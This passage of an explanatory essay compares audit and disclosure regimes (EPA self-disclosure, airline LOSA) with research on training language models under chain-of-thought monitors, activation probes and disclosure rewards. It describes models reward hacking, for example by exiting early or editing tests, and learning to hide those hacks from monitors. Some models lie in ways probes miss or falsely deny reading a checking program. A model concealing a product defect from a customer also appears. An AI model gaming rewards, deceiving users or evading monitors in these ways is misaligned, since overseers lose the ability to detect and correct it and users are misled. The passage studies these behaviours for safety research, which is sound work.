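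The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Suppose a company saved $40,000 by running without a filter, and the punitive part of the fine is $100,000. It pays $140,000 if inspectors catch it and $40,000 if it discloses after an audit. If the chance of being caught is 20 percent, silence costs it $28,000 on average, so the discount isn't large enough to make disclosure the less expensive choice. A company that discloses would also have to pay for the filter. As in the reporting inequality, the offer works best where inspectors would probably have found the violation anyway.

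Short and Toffel found some support for this in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they involved missing paperwork more often and emissions less often. Companies may have confessed to small violations and hidden large ones, or audits may simply be good at finding missing paperwork. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

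*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined what happened after companies disclosed violations. Regulators inspected them less, and those that also committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. These improvements suggest that inspecting them less was not a mistake, as it could have been if companies were using small confessions to avoid attention. The environmental measure matters because a plant that regulators inspect less often will tend to show fewer violations even if nothing has changed.

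The result suggests that disclosure was a useful sign that a company could be trusted. It is weaker evidence that the policy caused the improvement, because a company that had just hired a better environmental manager might have both disclosed more and polluted less.

Companies wanted stronger protection. After cases like the one against Coors, more than 20 states passed laws that made audit documents privileged, gave immunity for disclosed violations, or both. The EPA opposed many of these laws because they could keep evidence of serious pollution secret. It used its power over state environmental programmes to make several states narrow them.

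### Correcting what nobody may punish

Suppose a LOSA observer watches a captain who can't land the aircraft properly in a crosswind. ICAO's form has a category for this problem but no space for the captain's name. Unless the landing is dangerous enough for the observer to speak up, he will fly again tomorrow, and the airline will learn only that one of its crews had a problem. To identify him, the airline still needs the simulator tests and line checks that the audit's supporters consider unrealistic.

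The audit is more useful when the problem lies in the procedure. In an FAA example, crews must make a callout during the descent. If 5 percent of crews get it wrong, the fault may lie with those crews, but if 50 percent do, the callout is probably badly designed, and the airline can change it without knowing who missed it. The audit can also easily miss rare problems. ICAO suggests observing about 50 crews in a large fleet, and an error that occurs on one flight in a hundred has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in 50 flights.

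An airline still has to act on what an audit finds. The airline in ICAO's example set up committees on checklists and unstabilised approaches. The approach committee's work led the airline to replace the "perfect approach" in its old procedures with realistic tolerances. Some of what observers had recorded as bad flying was partly the fault of the old, unrealistic rule. Changes take time, and the FAA recommends waiting about three years before repeating the audit to see whether they worked.

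The military can act against individuals through its legal investigation, and it requires its services to track safety recommendations from joint investigations until someone has carried them out. The EPA gives the discount only if the company corrects the problem, so a company that discloses a leak and leaves it running loses its protection. The National Assessment has no comparable mechanism. It could show that Kentucky's scores were inflated, but not which schools had inflated them, because it tested only a sample of students. The state would have had to redesign its own test or audit the schools separately.

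An audit that protects the people it observes doesn't protect their managers, who may resist its findings. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department ran a cockpit audit similar to LOSA. The data were sound, but the flight operations and training departments felt threatened by another department telling them what was wrong and were not very receptive. A few years later, the airline ran a successful LOSA after giving both departments and the pilots' union seats on the steering committee. Including them made the findings easier to act on, but it also gave the departments the findings could hurt most a say in what the observers looked for.

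## Training experiments with a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward

The organisers of LOSA report no comparison of the same crews on graded and ungraded flights. Researchers who train language models can make that kind of comparison fairly easily. They train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let a monitor's verdict lower only one copy's reward, and use a separate check to count how often each cheats.

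### What the reasoning revealed before anyone penalised it

OpenAI published the first experiment of this kind in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues began by monitoring a model without penalising what it wrote. The model, then OpenAI's most advanced, was being trained on coding tasks that required it to add a feature to a repository and pass all the unit tests.

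Two hacks spread to nearly every task. In one, the model ended the program before all the tests had run, and the environment counted that as a pass. In the other, it made the code send a signal that makes the testing software skip a test. Both hacks leave a recognisable line in the code, so once the researchers knew about the hacks, they could find them with a text search and check which ones the monitors had missed. The table gives each monitor's *recall*, the share of these hacks that it flagged, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that the text search confirmed.

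| Monitor | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning and actions | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

When GPT-4o could read the reasoning, it missed 5 percent of the hacks instead of 40 percent. Its precision was probably higher than the figure in the table, because it was looking for any kind of cheating and the text search recognised only two kinds. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, read the same reasoning and caught very few hacks. It often gave no verdict, so it may have had trouble following the instructions rather than understanding the code.

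The monitor also found hacks that worked on only one task. In one case, the model found a compiled copy of the reference solution that someone had forgotten to delete, and copied the answer from it. In some cases where the monitor failed to flag one of the two common hacks, it had identified the hack but rated the attempt acceptable because the model had also written some working code. A stricter prompt might prevent these misses.

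These recall figures cover only hacks the researchers eventually learned about. Baker and colleagues had found few others by hand, but they acknowledge there may be many that neither they nor the monitor noticed.

### When the verdict lowers the reward

For the main experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model and made cheating easy to measure by letting the model edit the unit tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one after the researchers undid the edits. This check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. It misses other kinds of cheating, so it gives a minimum estimate of how often the model cheated.

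One copy of the model earned its reward by passing the tests. The other also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

The unpenalised copy cheated more as training went on. By the halfway point, the monitor was flagging almost all of its cheating. Nobody had improved the monitor, so it was catching a larger share because the model had become more open about what it was doing.

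The penalised copy wrote more honest solutions and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical attempt, the model went through a few sensible approaches in its reasoning, named some files to look at, and then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

A made-up example shows why this is a bad result for anyone who relies on the monitor. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the unpenalised copy cheats 800 times and the monitor misses 10 of those cases, while the penalised copy cheats 400 times and the monitor misses 395. The penalty has halved the cheating, but undetected cheating is about forty times as common.

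A real developer would miss fewer hacks than the near-zero recall suggests, because this monitor read only the model's reasoning and couldn't see its actions. An edited test file is easy to spot, and Baker and colleagues say such simple hacks got through only because of this restriction. They also expect complicated hacks to be harder to hide, since the model may have to work them out in writing. The experiment shows that the reasoning lost its value as evidence, which matters most when the actions are hard to interpret.

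Baker and colleagues also tried the same monitor outside the reward, as a filter on finished work. They let the model attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor didn't flag. Early in training, the penalised copy produced more honest solutions and no more cheating than the unpenalised copy. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised copy's accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the unpenalised copy's.

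By the middle of training, the unpenalised copy often used up all 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor didn't flag. If the monitor flags 98 percent of attempts at a task, all 32 are flagged about 52 percent of the time. So separation left many tasks unsolved, whereas the penalty produced solutions that the developers couldn't trust.

A developer with a reliable count of cheating could apply the penalty, stop training when the model began to hide its cheating, and keep the early improvement. Developers rarely have such a count outside an experiment built to provide one. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model performs slightly worse or costs more to run. They call this sacrifice a *monitorability tax*. Developers can avoid some of it. For example, a company that wants to show users polite reasoning can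 have a second model write a summary instead of training the original reasoning to be polite.

### The same experiment on open models

Only OpenAI could rerun that experiment, because it used the company's own models and training tasks. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reports a reproduction on models whose weights anyone can download. As before, the models learned to fool the monitor and kept misbehaving, but probes of their activations still detected signs of the hack.

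The reproduction used two environments. In one, a model could solve basic Python problems honestly. In the other, a puzzle called Largest Island, a model could earn the reward only by hacking, so a penalty on the reasoning had little chance of producing honest work. The Python result is more worrying because the models had an honest way to satisfy both the tests and the monitor but still ended up hiding hacks.

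*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tracked hacking over the course of training in a similar Python environment. The 7-billion-parameter model could see two unit tests, and the researchers held back a third to check whether its code really solved the problem. They first trained it briefly on code written only to pass the visible tests, so that it would hack at all. With the monitor's verdict in the reward, hacking fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model began writing reasoning that got past the monitor, and hacking returned.

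The toy model of hacking and disclosure showed the same fall and rebound. This agreement is encouraging, but one curve can't confirm the toy model. The match was also incomplete, because OpenAI's penalised agent was still cheating less than the unpenalised one at the end of training.

Another language model also rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on *legibility*, or how easily a person could follow it, and *coverage*, or how completely it explained the final answer. Legibility was close to 4 in all cases. Coverage was higher with the penalty than without it, at 1.67 versus 0.81 on the Python tasks and 3.27 versus 2.13 on a set of mathematics tasks. The monitor was nevertheless less accurate with the penalty in both environments.

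So the reasoning looked more thorough as it became less informative about hacking. The models mostly wrote clear reasoning for an honest solution and then did something else, rather than writing the garbled or secretive text that can be a sign of a hidden hack. Somebody who checked for obfuscation by reading a sample would probably have been reassured.

### Penalising only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found two mechanisms by which a model's reasoning can become obfuscated even when developers hide it from the grader and penalise only bad outputs.

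The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answer, and training reinforces any reasoning that tends to lead to a well-scored answer. A penalty on the answer can therefore change the reasoning too, even if the grader never reads it. Suppose half of a model's reasoning openly discusses a trick and half doesn't. The answer mentions the trick 80 percent of the time after open reasoning and 20 percent of the time after the other kind. If the grader subtracts 1 whenever the answer mentions the trick, the average penalty is 0.8 after open reasoning, 0.2 after the other kind, and 0.5 overall. Open reasoning scores 0.3 below average, so training makes it rarer.

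The policy-gradient formula shows where this happens. The term that training adjusts splits into a part for the reasoning $c$ and a part for the answer $y$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

Ordinary training multiplies both parts by the whole reward, including the penalty for a bad answer. One remedy, *reward targeting*, leaves that penalty out of the first part, so the penalty adjusts only the words of the answer. The other, *mind and face*, uses separate networks with no shared weights to write the reasoning and the answer. Each remedy addresses only one of the two mechanisms.

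The paper reports that the remedies gave a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that developers could improve either monitorability or task performance without reducing the other. But the benefit may be uneven. In an early round of these experiments, the two-network arrangement kept a penalised word in the reasoning in some runs and lost it in others.

The effect was also easy to produce in that early round. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its answer. This was the first word they tried, and in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning as well.

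Avoiding a word is harmless, but another task in the same round involved real cheating. The researchers altered a puzzle so that the model could pass only by reading the answer from the checking program or tampering with it. They then had a judge penalise any output that talked about reading the program. The model also mentioned reading the program less in its reasoning, but it kept reading it. In most attempts, it read the program and, in the same turn, told the judge that it couldn't.

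These penalties targeted what the model wrote about its cheating, while the cheating itself was still rewarded. An output grader that recognised and penalised the hack would discourage it. The experiments are therefore a better argument against penalising admissions of bad actions than against penalising the actions themselves, although the two mechanisms could still operate when the actions are penalised.

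### Habits that spread to other tasks

Another group of researchers tested whether obfuscation spreads beyond the tasks that caused it. If it didn't, developers could penalise reasoning in a few environments and trust their monitors elsewhere. The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with information that the model was supposed to ignore, such as a leaked score for each option or the user's mistaken belief. Training rewarded the model for choosing the option that this information pointed to and penalised it for admitting that it had used the information.

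The researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on three of the sets and tested them on the fourth, leaving out each set in turn. They also tested the models on medical questions in which a user stated a dangerous false belief. In some runs, they penalised admissions in the chain of thought, and in others only admissions in a summary written after it.

Both kinds of penalty could produce obfuscation that carried over to question sets the models had never trained on. The models still picked the rewarded option, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In one medical case, a user believed in treating a burn with essential oils. The model claimed in its reasoning to be unsure about basic first aid, then agreed with the user. That run included no medical training, and its penalty did not apply to the model's reasoning.

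The size of this effect is uncertain. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs, so they show what is possible rather than typical. When the researchers removed the special formatting that marked the leaked information, obfuscation under the reasoning penalty carried over less strongly. For the larger model, it appeared with two of the four left-out sets. The hacks also needed no planning, because the model only had to choose an option.

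Even so, a developer can't assume that a penalty affects only the environments where it applies. A LOSA observer can hope that a pilot who hides mistakes from an examiner will relax on an ordinary flight, but these models had no separate way of behaving when they weren't being graded.

### Training on the task reward alone

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports that, in two of its three environments, some models hid their hacks even though no grader penalised their reasoning or their descriptions of what they had done. In the mathematics environment, the grader accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. In the other, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The grader tested only whether the result compiled, so an empty, trivially true statement would pass.

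The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in two environments under the task reward alone, but held up on the Python tasks. When the researchers added the monitor to the reward, its accuracy got worse in all three.

Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure because it also depends on how common hacking is. A monitor that catches half of all hacks and never raises a false alarm is right 95 percent of the time if the model hacks on 10 percent of attempts, but only 55 percent of the time if it hacks on 90 percent. The reasoning behind each hack could be equally revealing in both cases. Hacking grew during these runs, which probably explains part of the fall in accuracy. That growth can't easily explain the further fall under the penalty, because hacking grew more slowly in the runs with the penalty. The researchers also read some of the attempts and found reasoning with correct intermediate steps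 followed by an answer that exploited the flaw.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, avoided this problem by also measuring the share of hacks that a monitor caught. They trained three open models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. The third was a programming problem that rewarded code for passing some but not all of ten tests. They also trained control copies on correct rewards.

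By the end, the models trained on faulty rewards exceeded the word limit every time, favoured Gemini at least 93 percent of the time, and hacked 59 to 67 percent of the programming problems. The control copies never exceeded the limit or favoured Gemini, and 11 to 15 percent of their programs met the definition of a hack. On average, the monitor flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about how to stay within it. A more capable monitor did only slightly better overall, and no better on the Gemini task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

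On these tasks the monitor mostly did badly from the start, although the title refers to degradation. The reasoning never revealed the hack. That is still a problem for developers, but a different one from having a model that used to admit its hacks and then stopped.

It also contrasts with OpenAI's unpenalised agent, which likewise trained on a faulty task reward and became more open over time. The most likely explanation is that the hacks differ. To rig a test, a model has to find the right file and decide what to change, and it tends to work this out in writing, whereas a preference for long answers or for Gemini requires no plan. Similarly, Baker and colleagues had noticed in their own work that monitors of reasoning were less effective against simple hacks based on formatting or trigger phrases.

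The results also varied with the random seed. On the programming task, the two OpenAI models in Yan and Hewitt's experiment kept drafting solutions in their reasoning in some runs, which gave the monitor something to check. In other runs with the same settings but a different seed, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will stay monitorable.

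Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the models were hiding a conflict between their instructions and their reward. They removed the word limit from the prompt, so long answers no longer broke any instruction. The monitor did worse on two models and better on the third, which tended to list the many topics it would cover. Reasoning can therefore be uninformative even when the instructions and the reward don't conflict.

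Their remedy is to tell the model what earns a high reward. After a first training run, another language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and writes eight guesses about what raises the score. The researchers keep the guess that most improves an untrained model's reward. They then train a fresh copy, including the guess in the prompt for half of its attempts but updating the weights as if it had not been there. The copy learns to state the aim in its reasoning without being told. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18 to 85 percent, while the average hacking rate fell only from 87 to 79 percent.

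This makes hacks visible without penalising the model for revealing them, but it requires a second training run and causes more false alarms. On the Gemini task, the monitor began to flag models that had trained on the correct reward, because their reasoning now mentioned making the scores as equal as possible regardless of quality. A simpler use of the method may be for developers to read the guess themselves. One guess was that the programming reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test. A developer who read that could repair the reward instead of training a model to reveal the flaw.

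### Why a penalty sometimes does no visible harm

Some experiments with graded reasoning did not end in obfuscation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes several in which OpenAI applied various amounts of training pressure to reasoning and found no change in the properties it tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. OpenAI ran these experiments after discovering that some of its graders had accidentally been given reasoning, and all but one involved more affected attempts than the training of any released model.

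Redwood finds this compelling for the properties that OpenAI tested. It is less sure about other properties, because training may change some features of reasoning much faster than the rest. For example, a model that mentions a worrying goal once in a thousand attempts could stop mentioning it without any change in how confident it sounds or in its general monitorability score.

The strength of the pressure is one plausible reason for the different results. In the 2025 experiment, the model lost its reward after a single flag. When a grader can merely see the reasoning, its scores may barely depend on it. Redwood estimates that the effect is roughly proportional to how much of the variation in reward the reasoning accounts for, measured by standard deviation. If that share is one ten-thousandth, a million attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100 attempts in which it accounted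 for all the variation. This rule of thumb comes from basic theory, and nobody has tested it thoroughly. By the same rule, even a tiny influence could add up over the very long training runs of large developers.

The length of training matters for the same reason. The penalty looked good for the first quarter of OpenAI's run and the first 400 steps of the Python run, and researchers who stopped at either point would have recommended it. With longer training, hiding can also reduce a model's performance less. In the early output-penalty experiments, models under the judge's penalty passed 82.6 percent of the puzzles on average, 11 points below models without it. In one run four times as long, the model reached 87 percent and hardly ever mentioned reading the checking program in its reasoning.

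Hiding is hardest when the model needs its written reasoning to do the task. The team that ran the Python and Lean experiments tested this with equations such as $32u + 4 = 3044$. They rewarded models for getting the right answer while convincing a monitor that they would get it wrong. This is a stronger incentive than a penalty for flagged hacks, because it directly rewards the model for misleading the monitor.

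A model with 3 billion parameters could fool the monitor almost every time, but only by leaving out steps it needed, which lowered its accuracy from nearly 100 percent to about 60 percent. This loss corresponds to $k$ in the toy model, the reward lost by hiding, and was about 40 percent of the task reward. A 7-billion-parameter model didn't face the same trade-off, presumably because it could do more of the arithmetic without writing it down. When the researchers told the monitor to expect missing steps, the larger model took much longer to fool it, but eventually succeeded 90 percent of the time.

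So the same task can keep a small model's reasoning monitorable but not a larger one's. But size alone is a poor predictor. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the model with 120 billion parameters was not consistently easier or harder to monitor than the one with 20 billion. Monitorability seems to depend on how hard the hack is for the particular model, and Baker and colleagues expect future models to do more without legible reasoning.

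There is strong evidence that a direct penalty can ruin the reasoning as a source of information. The evidence comes from several groups and includes tasks with an honest solution. It is much less clear how often this would happen in a commercial training run, because most of the open models were small and the researchers chose or built tasks with an easy hack. The damage may be repairable, because *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that further training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded reasoning.

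Leaving the penalty out is safer, but the Lean, mathematics and word-limit results show that it doesn't guarantee informative reasoning. Developers who keep their monitor out of the reward still need to check how well it works. As OpenAI did, they can plant a hack that they can detect without the reasoning and count how many instances the monitor catches. They would need to repeat this check during training and with several kinds of hack, because a monitor that catches every rigged test may still miss a preference for Gemini.

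## Training experiments with internal detectors and with rewards for disclosure

A model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning can write something else. It has less obvious control over its activations, so a detector that reads them might stay accurate even when its output is used in the reward. Developers could also reward the model for informative reasoning instead of penalising it for revealing a hack. If either approach works, developers may not need to separate detection from sanction as strictly as OpenAI advised in 2025.

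### Lie detectors in preference learning

In preference learning, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the effects of using a probe to help with the comparisons. They used language models to write roughly 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's internal log shows that a fault led the app to recommend unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, the deceptive answer is no.

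Cundy and Gleave simulated two kinds of labeller. Expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth, while cheap ones miss the lies and like them better. A probe trained on 5 percent of the examples checked the rest, and any answer it flagged went to an expensive labeller. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. The simulated labels included some noise, so an undetected lie beat the truth about 73 percent of the time. (The paper says that a detected lie beat the truth about 5 percent of the time, but its formula gives 12.)

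These payoffs reward a model for lying selectively. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ points on average. That is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever the probe catches more than a third of lies. With a probe that caught 57 percent of lies, indiscriminate lying would have earned 0.29 points. A model trained with that probe still lied in 93 percent of its answers, because it had learned to tell lies that the probe missed.

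How often the models lied depended heavily on the training method. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second model trained on the labels scores them. In DPO, the model learns directly from the pairs of answers in the dataset and never tries out its own. Cundy and Gleave give these results for three of their models, each tested on 100 questions:

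| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the wider set of runs, GRPO models lied more than 85 percent of the time when the probe caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies. The lying rate of DPO models rose gradually as detection fell, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of detection. This is probably because GRPO lets a model try many lies and reinforces the ones that score well, whereas DPO shows it only one truthful and one deceptive answer per question.

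The probe's recall depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. In these experiments, the probe caught about 68 percent of lies when the threshold was set to flag one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 91 percent when it was set to flag one in 100. A developer who chose the first threshold to save the expensive labellers' time could end up with a dishonest model.

How far the model could drift from its starting point also mattered. GRPO subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new model and the original, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. With a probe that caught about 70 percent of lies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies, and at 0.001 they all followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". With a probe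 that caught about 90 percent of lies, $\beta$ made much less difference.

Training pushed many of the deceptive GRPO models' lies just below the probe's threshold, but they still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught these lies by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train this way to use a probe that catches more than 90 percent of lies, a training method that explores little, a strong drift limit and an additional monitor not used in training. Some of this advice would be hard to follow at a large company, because companies usually get better results from methods that explore and, as Cundy and Gleave note, modern training of reasoning models uses ever weaker drift limits. They tested only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and those models had already learned to be fairly honest. The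 experiment also didn't measure how useful the honest answers were. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception, presumably because it was better at predicting which lies the probe would miss.

### Changing the words or changing the activations

A model can fool a probe by saying the same thing with different activations, or by choosing words that produce innocent-looking activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a follow-up to this work, added a deception probe to the reward for coding tasks that a model could pass by writing the expected test results into its code. Some models stayed honest, some kept cheating with altered activations, and some cheated while writing text that got past the probe, typically by adding a justification for the hack.

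Activations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the reward included the probe, so a probe can lose accuracy even if developers keep it out of the reward. The penalty mainly changed what the models wrote, probably because the probe's score enters the policy-gradient formula only through the reward $R$. The update makes high-reward text more likely, but it isn't computed from how changes in activations would affect the probe's score. With a large enough penalty and a strong enough drift limit, the models stayed honest, as Cundy and Gleave had also found.

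One way to keep altered activations from distorting a probe's readings is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

Two probes flag doubtful claims as the model writes, and the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct each one. During training, the frozen copy then reads the model's response, and other probes estimate from the copy's activations whether the response dealt with the error. This estimate is part of the reward, along with scores for clarity and relevance. Prasad and colleagues trained the reward probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked claims by searching the web.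 Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800 to run, whereas using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model, mostly because it inserted corrections into answers as the model wrote them. These insertions made the rest of each answer more careful, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The remaining 10 came from the model hallucinating less when it answered unaided. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model produced roughly 30 percent fewer hallucinations.

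To check whether training had spoiled the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 possible corrections. Gemini judged about as many of the chosen corrections successful as when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. These results are encouraging, but the probe comparison covered only one training run, and Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes. A false correction that Gemini accepted could therefore have passed both the probes and the evaluation, unless the team's manual checks caught it.

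The frozen copy probably doesn't explain all of this success. The trained model can't alter the activations that the probe reads, but it can still choose words that produce misleading activations in the copy. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model, and their GRPO models learned to evade it. The two experiments differed more in their incentives than in their probes. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth. Prasad and colleagues' model gained nothing from a false correction except the probe's own reward, which it could also earn with a good correction. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier than evading the probe, and acknowledge that this could change with further training.

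The reward never used the probes for detecting doubtful claims, so this system already kept some of its detectors separate from training. On the trained model's answers, these probes caught 56 to 61 percent of hallucinations, and 85 to 88 percent of the claims they flagged were hallucinations.

Probes that play no part in training can also keep working when training penalizes a model's written reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, which reproduced OpenAI's experiment on open models, found that simple probes kept a high recall when reading activations from the part of each attempt where the model was writing its innocent-looking reasoning. Hacking also weakened the relationship between the activations during the reasoning and those during the answer, as one would expect if the model reasons about one solution and produces another.

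High recall alone doesn't make a probe useful, because a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. Training the probe also requires labeled examples of hacking, and a developer who could label them reliably would have less need for the probe. Even so, the result shows that a model can hide a hack from one kind of monitor without hiding it from another.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

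Penalising a model for revealing a hack teaches it to reveal less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues instead propose rewarding reasoning that helps predict what the model will do. They don't need to know which outputs are hacks, because they measure how much better each output fits its own reasoning than it fits the reasoning from other attempts at the same task.

The method starts by sampling $n$ attempts at a task $x$, each with reasoning $c_i$ and output $y_i$. The model then calculates how likely it would have been to produce each output after each of the $n$ pieces of reasoning. The reward for attempt $i$ is

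$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\ln \pi(y_i \mid x, c_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning, and the second uses the output's average probability after all the pieces of reasoning. Dividing by the output's length, $|y_i|$, keeps long outputs from getting a higher reward just for their length. Averaged over many attempts, the quantity in brackets estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who has already seen the task.

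Suppose a model skips the tests in two of four attempts and solves the problem in the other two. Leaving aside the output's length, if its reasoning gives no hint of which it will do, the probability of skipping is 0.5 after each piece of reasoning, and the reward is $\ln(0.5/0.5)$, or zero. If the reasoning reveals the plan, the probability of skipping might be 0.9 in the two attempts that mention it and 0.1 in the other two. The average is still 0.5, so a skipping attempt earns $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. An honest attempt earns the same amount if its reasoning states that it will solve the problem honestly.

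The formula gives no reward for disclosing a form of cheating that every attempt shares. If the model openly plans to skip the tests in all four attempts, and skipping has a probability of 0.9 after each plan, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.9)$, which is again zero. Reasoning earns a reward only if it distinguishes one output from the alternatives. In practice, attempts also differ in the details of their code, so the model can earn some reward by describing those details.

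Such details may not help a monitor, however. Stating the sorting method in the reasoning helps predict the code but doesn't show whether the model will hack. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues introduced the objective in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, where they prove that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to help a monitor. If reasoning adds $I$ nats of information about whether the model hacks, it can raise the accuracy of even an ideal monitor by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. With 0.02 nats, the maximum gain is 20 percentage points, however much the reasoning reveals about sorting.

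The newer method adds two safeguards. First, within each group of attempts, it treats all rewards above a cutoff as equal, so the model gains most by improving its least informative reasoning. Second, it limits how far the model's outputs after a given piece of reasoning can differ from the original model's. Without this constraint, the model could invent a private code, such as writing "carefully" before every hack, that would predict the hack perfectly but mean nothing to a human reader. The reward for information trains only the model's reasoning, and the constraint only its outputs.

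This separation is looser than a strict rule would allow, because the reward depends on the model's reasoning. But the reward doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so the model has no particular monitor to fool and loses no reward for writing that it intends to cheat.

### Repairing a model that had learned to hide

To test the method, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models to pass programming tests while satisfying a monitor. They then tried to repair the model that hacked most, meaning the one that most often wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The table gives averages over several repair runs.

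| Model | Hacks | Correct solutions | Recall on hacks | False alarms on other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Repaired without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The version without the constraint hacks least and has the highest recall, but it is less useful because it solves only about a fifth of the problems, so most of its attempts are ordinary failures. In 1,000 attempts at these average rates, the monitor would flag about 238, of which only 58 would be hacks. With the constraint, the monitor would flag about 128, of which 99 would be hacks. It would still miss 167 hacks, far fewer than the 851 it would have missed before the repair, but too many for the monitor to be reliable.

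The repaired model mainly cheated less, rather than cheating as often and admitting it. To find out why, the researchers had each version of the model write code from the other's reasoning. The unrepaired model solved 47.6 percent of the problems when given the repaired model's reasoning, almost the same as when the repaired model wrote the code itself. The repaired model solved only 10.8 percent when given the unrepaired model's reasoning. The repair had therefore shifted the model towards reasoning that led to correct code even when the unrepaired model wrote it. The remaining hacks also became easier to detect.

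During the repair, the model got no reward for passing tests, so it no longer had a reason to hack. The earlier paper tested the objective under the harder condition where hacking was still rewarded, combining it with rewards for the task and for satisfying the monitor. It reports that the objective prevented obfuscation and reduced hacking when the task reward was flawed. It also compared the objective with a reward that used correct labels to reward the model whenever the monitor's verdict was right. The two kept the reasoning monitorable about equally well, although the objective needs no labels.

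The researchers also repaired the model that had learned concealment from synthetic documents. It acts as a customer-support agent for a fictional company and can see internal reports of product defects. In one example, a customer asks whether the company has identified a fault that leaks the names of Wi-Fi networks. Before the repair, the model reasoned that there was no public notice about the fault and answered no, even though an internal report confirmed the fault. After the repair, it cited the report and answered yes.

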